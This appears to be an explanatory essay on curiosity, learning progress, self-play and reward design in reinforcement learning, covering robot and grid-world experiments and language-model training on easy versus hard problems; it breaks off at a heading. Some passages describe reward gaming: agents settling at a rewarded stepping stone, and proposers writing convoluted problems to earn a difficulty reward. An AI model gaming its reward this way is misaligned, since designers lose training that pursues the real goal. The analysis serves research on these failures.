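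Over 100 repetitions, the curious robot learned to predict the middle case about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random. But in a typical run, the random robot was ahead for the first 3,000 actions because the curious robot was still exploring the easy sounds. Seeking learning progress can therefore delay harder tasks as well as lead to them.

The main experiment used a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's playmat, with one toy to bite and another to bash. The robot could turn its head, bash with a leg, or crouch and bite. Three sensors detected whether an object was in view, in the robot's mouth, or swinging in front of it. The robot wasn't programmed with the facts that biting works only on an object and that it had to look at the toy it was bashing to detect the swing.

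In a typical run, the robot began with random movements and then spent most of its time looking around. Next it bit and bashed in all directions, usually at nothing. After that it began to look towards the toys, and finally it bit the toy it could bite and bashed the one it could bash. Oudeyer and colleagues found that at times in this last phase, the robot matched the action to the right toy 30 times more often than it would have by choosing at random.

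Each run with the real robot took hours, so Oudeyer and colleagues built a model of the playmat from several thousand recorded actions and ran 200 simulated experiments. The robot went through a period of regularly biting successfully in all of them, and of regularly bashing successfully in 78%. In 34%, it went through the full sequence of just looking, then using each movement on the wrong things, and then using each on the right toy. The order varied, and in some runs bashing came before biting.

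This is good evidence that learning progress can put activities in a rough order of difficulty without a teacher. The robot also left an easy activity, looking around, once it had nothing more to learn there. But the experiment had no extrinsic reward to draw the robot away from what it was curious about, and everything the robot learned took a single action. The toys came to rest after each action, and the robot considered only one step ahead. The experiment therefore leaves open whether learning progress can get an agent to complete a long sequence, such as ten Advances in a row.

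### Choosing goals instead of actions

One way to reach longer sequences is to measure progress on goals. In a goal-exploration process, the agent picks an outcome, tries to bring it about, and records what happened. Failed attempts are still useful, because an agent that aims for the eighth cell and gets to the third has learned a way to reach the third.

Suppose the agent in the ten cells sets itself goals of the form "reach cell n" and ignores the 0.1 from Take while it practises. Acting at random, it gets from the first cell to the second in half of its attempts, to the fifth in 6% and to the tenth in 0.2%. It makes the fastest progress on the nearest cells. Once it can reach the fifth cell every time, random actions from there bring it to the tenth in 3% of attempts, 16 times as often as before. Reaching the nearer cells gives the agent intermediate successes that the extrinsic reward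 doesn't provide. A designer still had to choose to define the goals by position in the row.

Agents can also invent goals by recombining words they already understand. An agent that knows what "grow plant" and "grasp lion" mean can try to grow a lion. Language allows an enormous number of such goals, but most may be impossible.

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) studies how an agent could track its progress over that many goals. Testing every goal regularly would take too long. If the agent updates its estimate for a goal only when it practises that goal, it misses the effect of practice on related goals. Earlier researchers often grouped the goals by hand, which requires someone who already knows which goals are alike.

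MAGELLAN uses a language model to predict the agent's chance of success from the wording of the goal and the scene. When the agent succeeds at one goal, the predictions for goals the model represents as similar also change. MAGELLAN estimates learning progress as the absolute difference between the current predictions and those from older copies of the predictor. The agent picks goals with probability proportional to this estimate, except for a share chosen at random, which falls from 100% to 20% during training.

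Gaven and colleagues tested an agent in Little-Zoo, a text game with plants, animals and furniture. The agent has to grow other things before it can grow a lion, and the plants need water. It was given 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible in the scene provided and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore. The researchers trained the agent, a small language model with 248 million parameters, for 500,000 episodes in each of eight runs.

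Among the agents that weren't given hand-made goal groups, only the one with MAGELLAN reached at least 90% success in every category of possible goal. An agent that tracked each goal separately never mastered the carnivore goals. MAGELLAN also predicted success on unseen goals with an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.53 for separate tracking and 0.09 for hand-made groups.

The agent with hand-made groups still learned faster, and much of its advantage came from expert knowledge of which goals to ignore. An agent that picks 20% of its goals at random from the full list gets a carnivore goal by chance once in 5,000 episodes. If it instead makes those random picks among five groups, one of which contains all the impossible goals, it gets a carnivore goal by chance once in 25 episodes.

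### When the agent writes its own problems

MAGELLAN's agent chooses tasks from a list, but a language model can write new ones. In asymmetric self-play, one player proposes tasks and another tries to solve them. The proposer gets the most reward for tasks that the solver can barely do, so as the solver improves, the proposer has to propose harder ones.

In Absolute Zero, one language model plays both roles. Its tasks concern a short computer program, an input and an output. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest: the output, an input that would produce the given output, or the program itself from examples. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answer. If the solver's average success rate on a task is s, the proposer earns

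1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and nothing if s is exactly 0 or 1.

If the solver makes eight attempts at each task, a task it solves once is worth 0.875 and a task it solves seven times is worth 0.125. A task it always or never solves is worth nothing.

This formula measures difficulty, not learning progress. If the answer to a task depends on a coin flip, the solver will succeed about half the time forever, and the proposer will keep earning about 0.5 for a task the solver can't learn from. Zhao and colleagues partly guard against this by running each program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ.

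Training started with a single trivial program, which returned its input unchanged, and used no problems written by people. The table gives average scores on coding and mathematics tests, and the last column combines the two averages.

| Training | Starting model | Curated examples | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
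| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

Zhao and colleagues report that their best model beat the previous best of its kind, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 1.8 points, but the two had different starting models. When both started from Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained on curated problems, was ahead by 1.8 points. Training without human-written problems therefore gave a worse result when the starting model was the same, though the gap was surprisingly small. The starting models had already learned from a vast amount of human text, so "zero data" describes only the last stage of training.

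It is less clear how much the proposer's choices mattered. Zhao and colleagues' full method had an overall score of 46.8, compared with 45.4 when they trained only the solver and 43.8 when they stopped showing the proposer its earlier tasks, which it had been told to depart from. In these fairly short runs, task variety seems to have mattered more than training the proposer to aim at the right difficulty.

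### Progress that never runs out

An agent that seeks progress instead of an easy reward can still get stuck on an easy source of progress. Suppose it can generate endless small variants of a puzzle, and its success on each one rises from 20% to 100% in ten tries, an average gain of 8 percentage points per try. On a hard skill that takes 5,000 tries to go from 0% to 100%, it gains an average of 0.02 points per try, 400 times less. If the agent always practises where it improves fastest, it will stay with the variants forever.

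Grouping the variants would solve this. If practice on one carries over to the next, each new variant soon starts near 100% and progress stops. If nothing carries over, the agent's average success across the group stays about the same, so the group shows no progress either. The difficulty is recognising that the variants belong together. Gaven and colleagues found that their predictor learned to place similar goals close to each other, but they warn that a fixed group can hide differences in competence between its members.

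Language models that write their own problems seem to fall into this trap. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion" with two causes. A typical system compares problems only with others in the same batch, so the proposer can cycle through the same few types from batch to batch. It also compares only wording, so a problem that tests the same reasoning skill in new words counts as new.

### Progress that isn't there

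Success rates from small samples vary by chance. If an agent's true success rate on an activity stays at 50% and it compares two sets of 25 attempts, the measured rates will differ by about 0.11 on average, which is close to the real progress of 0.15 on activity B. At a fixed success rate of 95%, the average difference would be about 0.05, and on an impossible task it would be zero. Noise therefore biases the agent towards activities where it succeeds about half the time, whether or not it is learning.

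Using 400 attempts in each set reduces the false progress at a 50% success rate to about 0.03. But the agent then needs 800 attempts per activity before it has an estimate, and it reacts slowly when real progress starts or stops. It can get more data sooner by sharing evidence between similar activities, as MAGELLAN does.

### Tasks with no intermediate successes

If an agent never succeeds at a hard task, it shows no progress, just as it would on an impossible one. Gaven and colleagues examined a case where the agent had mastered the easier goals and its learning progress was zero on every goal. All the methods for estimating progress were then equivalent, and the agent relied on random choice to find something new to learn. The version with hand-made groups again found it sooner.

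Proposers have the same difficulty. If the solver's true success rate on a task is 1%, it has only an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, so the proposer usually earns nothing for suggesting that task. A uniformly random agent on the full ten-cell row would succeed at least once in fewer than 1% of such sets of eight attempts.

*Explorer-Zero* (October 2026) is designed to provide intermediate successes within long tasks. The proposer explores an environment and writes tasks made up of several subtasks, and the solver earns reward for individual subtasks. As the solver improves, the proposer has to explore further and combine longer sequences. However, Shang and colleagues' results on mediocre rewards suggest that partial credit could lead a solver to settle for the subtasks it finds easy, especially if they don't help with the rest.

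An agent can also start from a hard task and generate simpler ones that lead towards it. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every proof. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, a proposer wrote a related but simpler one. For the last 300 theorems it proved, the solver had trained on more of these simpler problems as it got closer to each proof. This is consistent with the simpler problems helping the solver reach the harder proofs, although its general improvement could explain some of the pattern.

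### Odd but useless problems

Bailey and colleagues ran their self-play system for much longer than earlier researchers had, to see how far self-play could take a model beyond its original ability. The longer runs showed that a proposer rewarded only for difficulty can write problems that are hard because they are convoluted. The solver then spends its time on these problems and gets no better at anything else.

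The remedy is a third role, the guide, which is a copy of the starting model. It scores each proposed problem on how relevant it is to the unproved theorem and how cleanly it is stated. The proposer's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score, so a difficult but messy problem gets little reward. Without the guide, more than 80% of the proposer's problems eventually had conclusions that were strings of alternatives joined by "or", and the conclusions became very long. With the guide, the share of such problems stayed near that of the original theorems.

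The researchers compared the full system with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems. They estimated from curves fitted to the results that self-play would eventually solve 7% more theorems than the best ordinary method. The estimate seems fairly solid, since dropping parts of the data changed the fitted limit by only about 1%. After 200 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model had also solved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model, but this comparison favors the small model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem by then, while the large one had made only four.

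Freezing the proposer also hurt performance, because the solver soon exhausted the kinds of problem the proposer wrote. A fixed proposer could still be good enough for a short run, which may explain why Zhao and colleagues lost so little by leaving theirs untrained. The solver can also fail if its attempts at a problem become nearly identical. It then solves the problem every time or never, and the proposer gets no reward either way.

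Other work suggests that such failures are common. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) says that these systems are fragile and often plateau or collapse after a few rounds. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), reports that systems collapse by default when they don't filter the tasks that enter training or when nothing outside the model anchors the reward. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a finding that the filter matters more for stability than reward design, though it may be drawing on the same study as the survey.

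The most reliable methods return some of the teacher's work to people. Bailey and colleagues chose the theorems and wrote the guide's instructions after noting flaws in the problems generated during a long trial run. The proposer still chose which intermediate steps to practise, so people set only part of the curriculum. But this is a weaker case of self-development than the playmat robot, which had no target.

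### Does the agent learn anything beyond its surroundings?

Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agent-centric learning* that intrinsic motivation frees an agent from a single task but leaves it tied to its present environment. A drive for novelty leads the agent to more of that environment's states, and a drive for learning progress gives it a more accurate model of how that environment works, but what it learns may be of little use elsewhere.

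They give the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft that tries to gain as much control as possible over its surroundings. In a forest it might build a wooden fortress, which would not help it in a desert. They would prefer an agent that learned building techniques and the properties of materials. Their proposal is to reward the agent for keeping a library of knowledge, Z, that it can change in many predictable ways. If ω is a sequence of changes and Z′ is the resulting library, the reward is the largest value that the agent can achieve of

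H(Z′ | Z) − H(Z′ | Z, ω),

where H measures uncertainty. The first term is large when the library could turn into many different things. The second is small when the agent can predict what each change will do.

The criticism fits the playmat robot well, since it learned about two toys and the movements that affected them, but it fits Absolute Zero less well. Absolute Zero practised only on code, yet its maths scores rose by 10.9 points when it started from a general model and by 15.2 when it started from a coding model. Models trained on human-written coding problems gained only 0.65 points in maths on average. Some of Absolute Zero's improvement in maths must come from the mathematics in the human text its starting models were trained on, and the playmat robot had no such training.

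Once the agent can reach all ten cells whenever it tries, its learning progress is zero on every goal. It then has no intrinsic reason to prefer one action to another until the row changes.

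## Should an easy reward become less satisfying over time?

Another remedy is to lower the reward the agent learns from when it chooses Take, so that a smaller curiosity bonus can outweigh it. The official score would still count each Take as 0.1. Shang and colleagues proved that lowering a mediocre reward can speed up learning, which gives some reason to expect this to help.

### The best reward for a limited learner

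Designers usually train an agent on the same number they use to judge it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, separate the two. They call the measure of success fitness, which could be the number of meals an agent eats in its lifetime. The reward is whatever signal the agent learns from. The optimal reward r* is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

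r* = the reward r that maximises E[F(h)].

Here h is everything that happens during the lifetime of an agent that learns from r, F(h) is its fitness, and E is the average over many environments and lifetimes.

Fitness is one of the candidate rewards, so the optimal reward can't do worse than fitness on average. It can do better if the agent has limits, such as a short life or a poor memory. On this view, animals evolved to like play and exploration because these led indirectly to more offspring. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to reproductive success.

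Their main experiment used a six-by-six grid divided into four connected rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. The agent could move, open a box or eat. A closed box normally contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. An open box had a 10% chance of closing on each step. The agent used Q-learning, and its fitness was the number of meals it ate.

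Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. Each one assigned a reward between −1 and 1 to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, regardless of where the agent was. In one condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and could find food throughout. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half.

Agents with a reward based only on eating mostly loitered near one box and waited for it to close so they could open it again. Agents with the best reward function ran back and forth between the two boxes and ate from both. They got more meals in most layouts because walking between boxes took less time on average than the ten-step wait.

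| Agent's situation | Best reward, food throughout life | Best reward, food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, just opened a box, other box open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, just opened a box, other box closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box just opened | −0.01 to −0.05 | −0.05 |

When food was available throughout, the best reward function gave a positive reward for opening a box. When the boxes started out empty, it gave hungry agents a negative reward for opening one, but this was 0.04 higher than the reward they otherwise received while hungry. That difference was enough to make agents practise with empty boxes for 10,000 steps, so they could eat as soon as food appeared.

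Some of the benefit may have come more simply from optimism about untried actions, which made the agent explore more. The best reward based only on eating created this optimism by including a small penalty for being hungry. The best reward function beat rewards without this penalty by a large margin.

The agents chose their own experience, but the researchers found the agents' motive by simulating whole lifetimes. The researchers also picked the closing probability so that visiting both boxes would usually be worthwhile.

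### Eating the bait

Another experiment in this line of research is closer to the easy-reward problem. An agent on a six-by-six grid has an endless supply of worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm scores 0.04. If the agent instead carries the worm around several walls without eating it, it can use the worm as bait for a fish, which scores 1.

The researchers searched for the best reward for lifetimes of between 1,000 and 50,000 steps.

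| Length of life | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 12,000 steps | Slightly positive | Zero |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 steps | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |
| 26,000 steps or more | Strongly negative | Strongly positive |

Agents needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. Those that lived somewhat longer could learn but had too little time left to benefit, and the best reward discouraged them from eating fish. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward made eating worms unpleasant, so worms did not distract the agents from learning to fish. Agents that learned from the official scores, even with the best constant added to every reward, needed a lifetime of about 40,000 steps before fishing became the better choice.

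This is good evidence that changing the easy reward can help a learner get past it. But the best change was to turn the worm into a penalty, which is more drastic than making it less rewarding over time. The researchers could find the right penalty because they knew how long the agent would live and could test what happened when it fished, but an agent that has never caught a fish has neither advantage.

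A designed reward is also less useful if an agent can plan far ahead. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested a simulated bird that searched for worms at the ends of three corridors. They rewarded it for eating and for actions it had not taken recently in its current position. The second reward helped most at intermediate planning depths, where it sometimes improved performance as much as at least two extra steps of planning. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm it could see, no reward did better than one for eating alone.

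Singh and colleagues used a harder version in which the bird could see a worm only when standing on it. A bird rewarded only for eating caught about one worm in 10,000 steps, because it wrongly expected food where it had found food before. A bird that moved at random caught about 61, and one with the designed reward caught about 409.

The designed reward included a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last chose that action in that position. In the ten cells, an agent that chooses Take on every step would earn no bonus for it, while Advance would earn 0.99 after going unused for 100 steps. Like a bonus based on a state's share of visits, this one recovers with time, so the agent keeps exploring.

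### Expectation and aspiration

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* contrasts it with reinforcement, in which repeating a reward strengthens the behaviour that produces it. If habituation applies to rewards too, an easy reward could gradually motivate an agent less.

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested this idea, along with the habit of comparing what one has with what one wants. Their agents learned from

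f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q(s, a)) + w₃(r − ρ),

where r is the task reward, Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate for the action, and ρ is its aspiration level. The weights are between 0 and 1. The second term shrinks as the agent comes to expect a reward. The third is negative whenever a reward falls short of the aspiration level.

The researchers used grids with one source of food, worth a reward of 1, and some squares that were poisonous or hard to leave. In some environments the agent could stay at the food. In others, it moved to a random square after each meal. The table shows the average total task reward over a lifetime, after they tuned the weights and aspiration level for each kind of agent. Lifetimes ranged from 2,500 to 12,500 steps, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

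| Environment | Task reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small grid, agent moves after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Small grid, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid, agent moves after each meal | Very low | Very low | 103 | 130 |

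An aspiration level helped because every square without food fell short of it. The agent's value estimates for familiar squares dropped below zero, while those for unfamiliar squares stayed at zero, so it went somewhere new.

Expectation helped most when the food moved. In an example with four squares, the estimated value of the food square rose towards 100 for an agent with only the task reward. It settled at 5 for an agent with an aspiration level of 0.95, and at 1.04 for an agent with both extra terms. When the food disappeared, the agents with lower estimates gave up on the old square much sooner.

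Dissatisfaction did harm when the aspiration level was too high. On the large grid, some agents with only an aspiration level began to avoid the food. Dubey and colleagues studied this in a version where eating always sent the agent back to the start. Rewards there had fallen short of the agent's aspiration level so often that it gave the starting squares very low estimates and took needlessly long routes to the food. Adding the expectation term prevented this, because a reward of zero counts as a gain when the agent expects something worse. When agents had many similar options, they also stayed dissatisfied without doing any better. An aspiration level can also be too low. At −0.1, an agent would be content with empty squares and would probably never find the food.

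### Would dissatisfaction get an agent out of the ten cells?

None of these grids had a small source of food competing with a large one. In the ten-cell row, subtracting an aspiration level ρ from every reward still leaves Take 0.1 ahead of an Advance that earns nothing. But it changes how Take compares with untried actions, whose estimates start at zero. If ρ is 0.05, Take still gives 0.05, and an agent that always picks the highest estimate will stay with it. If ρ is 0.5, Take gives −0.4, so its estimate soon drops below zero and the agent tries Advance.

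The aspiration level must be somewhat higher than the easy reward because the untried tenth Advance is nine steps away. At γ = 0.99, the level must be above about 0.11 for the agent to keep going to the end, or above about 0.16 in a row of 50 cells.

This method is another form of optimism. In a task without end, a Q-learner that keeps a table of estimates and has a fixed aspiration level ρ behaves exactly as if all its estimates had started ρ/(1 − γ) higher, where γ is the discount factor. For ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, that is 50 higher. Dubey and colleagues report that their aspiration level can't be reduced to optimistic starting estimates, but the algebra suggests that this depends on which starting estimates are used in the comparison. The method should therefore share optimism's weaknesses, including its failure when an agent can't observe its rewards.

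A fixed aspiration level ρ doesn't help a policy gradient method with exact gradients. Subtracting ρ from every reward also lowers the average reward by ρ, so the advantages stay the same.

The expectation term could make the trap worse. Suppose w₂ is 1 and the other weights are zero. After many Takes, each one gives the agent an inner reward of only about 0.001, but that is still more than the zero it expects from an untried Advance, so it keeps taking.

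This term also makes an agent less patient. Q(s, a) includes all the rewards the agent expects later, so subtracting it gives those rewards less weight. In the long run, the agent acts as if its discount factor were γ/(1 + w₂). At γ = 0.99, any w₂ above about 0.46 lowers this discount factor below 0.68, where taking becomes the better choice in the ten cells. Dubey and colleagues' agents could have large weights on expectation without this problem because they had no easier food to choose.

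### Satiation and rising aspirations

Satiation can change the value of a reward at once because it depends on an animal's current needs. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes a 1971 experiment in which rats ran along an alley for food. Rats trained and tested while hungry ran faster than well-fed ones. A third group, trained while hungry but fed before the test, slowed down immediately, without having to learn from experience that the food had become less rewarding.

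One simple model that Barto discusses multiplies an internal state, such as hunger, by the attraction of the object. If both rewards in the ten-cell row are the same food, satiation reduces them by the same factor. The 10 remains a hundred times larger than the 0.1, so the agent has no more reason than before to prefer the hard reward. But it has less reason to do anything for food, so even weak curiosity can determine its behavior. A curiosity bonus of 0.01 is normally smaller than the reward for Take, but it becomes the larger of the two once hunger falls below a tenth of its full level.

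Habituation to Take alone would have a similar effect. Suppose each Take is worth 10% less to the agent than the one before. With a bonus of 0.01/√N for the Nth try of each action, an agent that looks one step ahead would try Advance after 24 Takes. Without habituation, it would never leave the first cell. The agent would still need some curiosity, because the value of Take approaches zero but never goes below it. It would also have to recover slowly from its habituation, or Take would become tempting again before the agent reached the end of the row.

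The hard reward should not fade in the same way. If it also lost 10% of its value each time, then after 22 completions it would be worth less than ten fresh Takes, and the agent would return to the easy reward.

A rising aspiration level avoids some of these difficulties. Suppose an agent has taken the easy reward for so long that its estimate for Take is 10, while its estimate for the untried Advance is still zero. If its aspiration level rises from 0 to 0.5 and its learning rate is 0.1, the estimate for Take falls below zero after about 220 more Takes, and the agent tries Advance. The aspiration level must rise above the reward that Take provides. An agent that only compares each reward with its recent average will find Take neither good nor bad.

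Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a more general rule for losing interest in goals an agent has mastered. The agent chooses goals according to

U = V − V̂,

where V̂ is its current estimate of the return from pursuing a goal and V is the return it would actually get. U is the total prediction error the agent can expect, with later errors discounted. In the ten cells, an agent that has learned everything about Take has V = V̂ = 10, so U is zero. If it underestimates the return from always advancing as 10, U for that goal is about 85.5.

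A weighted version, αV + (1 − α)U, lets the agent keep some interest in rewards it already understands. With α = 0.1, always taking would be worth 1 and always advancing about 86.5. Advancing would still be worth about 9.5 once the agent had learned its true return, so the agent would not go back to Take.

Gershman connects this rule to evidence about people. They enjoy a food less after eating it repeatedly, and they tend to prefer payments that increase over time, even when the total is lower. In a gambling task, people's momentary well-being depended strongly on whether recent results had been better or worse than they expected.

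The framework is difficult to apply because an agent needs some way to predict that V is higher than V̂ for a goal it has never reached. Gershman acknowledges that it is not yet a practical algorithm, and it is unclear how well it would work with very large numbers of goals.

Rewards could also change over generations. In Bailey (2025), *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated creatures inherit the weights of their reward function and an expectation of how much of each reward they will get. They update both from experience and pass them on to their offspring. The population learned, without a designer intervening during the simulation, to abandon a behaviour that its reward function had initially favoured but that harmed its chances of survival. But an easy reward of 0.1 does no harm to an agent that could be earning more, so survival alone might not put enough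 pressure on a population to give it up.

### Rewarding a stepping stone

Instead of making the easy reward less attractive, a designer could reward progress towards the hard one. But the agent might then treat an intermediate step as the goal. Singh and colleagues saw signs of this in the boxes experiment. Some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open more often than the best reward function did, but those agents neglected to eat.

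Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how severe the problem can be in a world with three states:

1. In the common state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with only a small probability ε on each step.
2. At the stepping stone, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
3. At the goal, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

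Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 20. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 a step. Now suppose a designer mistakenly gives the stepping stone a reward of 1. With this faulty reward, staying there earns 1 a step, while continuing to the goal earns only about 0.21. The agent stays, and its true reward is −1 on every step, the worst possible result. Any reward above about 0.2 for the stepping stone would have the same effect.

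Marklund and colleagues proved a more general result for this example, about faulty rewards that mix the true reward with a state's value. A state's value includes the rewards that can follow from it, so a stepping stone has high value even if its own reward is low. However small the share of value in the mixture, the agent stays at the stepping stone forever if M is large enough and ε small enough.

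Designers often add such rewards to speed up learning. The same error can arise when a program infers a reward from people's choices. For example, someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may prefer the taste or may only want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under one model of human choice and with enough comparisons between single steps, a standard method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward.

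The ten-cell row is more forgiving because the agent can't stay in a middle cell, but the agent can still repeat part of the journey. If a designer adds a reward b for reaching the second cell, an agent that alternates between Advance and Take earns (b + 0.1)/2 a step, while one that always advances earns (10 + b)/10. Alternating is better if b is above about 2.4. If the designer puts the extra reward in the fifth cell instead, repeating the first half is better only if b is above 9.8.

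Much smaller rewards can still trap an agent that hasn't found the reward of 10. If the designer adds a reward of 0.5 for reaching the second cell, the agent can average 0.3 a step by moving in and out of that cell, so the designer has tripled the easy reward. Potential-based shaping avoids this because the agent loses the extra reward when it goes back.

### What do animals do when food is free?

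Many animals will work for food even when the same food is freely available, so they must want more than food for the least effort. Psychologists call this behavior contrafreeloading. In 1963, Glen Jensen trained 200 rats to press a bar for food and then gave them a choice between the bar and a dish of free pellets. Many kept pressing the bar, and those with more rewarded presses in training tended to earn more of their food this way.

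Habit and hunger are unlikely to fully explain this behaviour. Training had given the rats a strong habit of pressing the bar, which could have kept them working. But in 1969 Allen Neuringer reported that pigeons and rats worked for food in the presence of free food even when he had not first deprived them of food.

Another explanation is that working gives an animal information about where else it could find food, which might be useful if the free supply ran out. This fits experiments on latent learning, in which rats learn the layout of a maze before they find food there. Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus favoured the information account in a 1997 review, and noted that animals do less unnecessary work when they are hungrier or the work is harder. A sated animal gives up little by exploring, as the satiation model also predicts.

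Gershman describes a 1974 experiment that shows how appealing information can be. Pigeons chose between an option that always gave food and one that gave it half the time. They preferred the second when a coloured light signalled in advance whether food was coming, but strongly preferred the first when the lights carried no information. The lights could not help them get more food, so the birds were not simply trying to find a better supply.

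Some animals may work for food because they enjoy the activity, as researchers have suggested of grey parrots. Children do something similar. In experiments that Gershman discusses, most four- and five-year-olds took a pencil within easy reach when an adult asked them to fetch one, but they tended to choose one they had to jump for when the adult invited them to play a game to get a pencil.

Cats are the best-known exception. In a 2021 study, Delgado, Han and Bain gave 17 pet cats a choice between a food puzzle and an open tray, and the cats generally ate more from the tray. Pet dogs in a later study were willing to work for food but did not prefer to.

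Contrafreeloading shows that animals sometimes work for food even when free food is available. It is weaker evidence that they will leave an easy reward to discover a better one, because the food they work for is usually the same as the free food. They also tend to eat some of both, so they give up little by working.

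## Does the same trap appear when language models are trained?

In the ten-cell row, an agent that keeps taking the easy reward never sees the later cells. A language model in training gets the next problem however it answered the last one, so easy problems don't keep it from seeing hard ones. It can still learn mostly from easy problems, because it rarely answers a hard one correctly.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

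Much of the reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming uses rewards that a computer can check. The model writes a solution, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, describe a simple version:

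1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
2. A program scores each attempt.
3. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average score.
4. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

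A problem therefore gives a signal only if the group contains both right and wrong answers. With eight attempts, the chance of this is 94% for a problem the model solves 30% of the time, but only 0.8% for one it solves 0.1% of the time. Hard problems are common. When Qu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on a widely used set of training problems, it solved fewer than half of them in 32 attempts at each. Some training systems discard problems without a signal to save computing time, so the model gets no further practice on them.

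An easy problem also stops giving a signal once the model has mastered it. At a success rate of 99%, only 8% of groups contain a mistake. This is different from the ten cells, where every Take earns 0.1 forever. But by then the model may have changed a lot, and those changes may have made hard problems harder to learn.

### Easy problems can slow progress on hard ones

Qu and colleagues tested this with 256 problems, chosen because Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed all 128 of its attempts at each. The model may still be able to solve some of them. If it solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row.

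They measured success with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The researchers trained the model on the hard problems alone and on mixtures with easier ones. The equal mixture used easy problems that the model initially solved about 30% of the time. They also tested the trained models on two mathematics competitions, AIME and the generally harder HMMT.

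| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |

Adding 1,000 easy problems cut accuracy on the hard ones from 13.6% to 2.2%, while accuracy on AIME rose by 12 percentage points, so testing only on AIME would have missed the loss. However, every trained model did better on the hard problems than the starting model, so the easy problems slowed progress without reversing it. Pass@16 was about the same with 1,000 easy problems as with 256. The extra easy problems seem to have made the model less reliable on hard problems without reducing the number it could occasionally solve.

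Qu and colleagues attribute the loss to ray interference, in which progress on one task holds back another. A simpler explanation is that the model trained less on the hard problems. If every run had the same number of training steps, the model that also trained on 1,000 easy problems made about a fifth as many attempts at each hard problem as the model trained on hard problems alone.

A smaller experiment helps to separate these explanations. The researchers trained the model on one hard problem and one easy problem, which was either closely related to the hard one or unrelated to it. The two easy problems were about equally difficult for the model before this training. The model learned the hard problem much more slowly when the easy problem was unrelated. Less practice can't easily explain this difference, because the model had one easy problem and one hard problem in both cases. But the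 experiment used only one small set of problems, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the related easy problem helped compared with training on the hard problem alone.

The hard problems in the table were also the training problems, so a model could have improved partly by memorising their answers. On HMMT, which wasn't part of the training, models trained on mixtures of easy and hard problems had higher accuracy than the model trained only on hard problems. Easy problems therefore seem to have improved the models' general mathematical ability while limiting their progress on the hardest training problems.

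### Can rewards for variety help?

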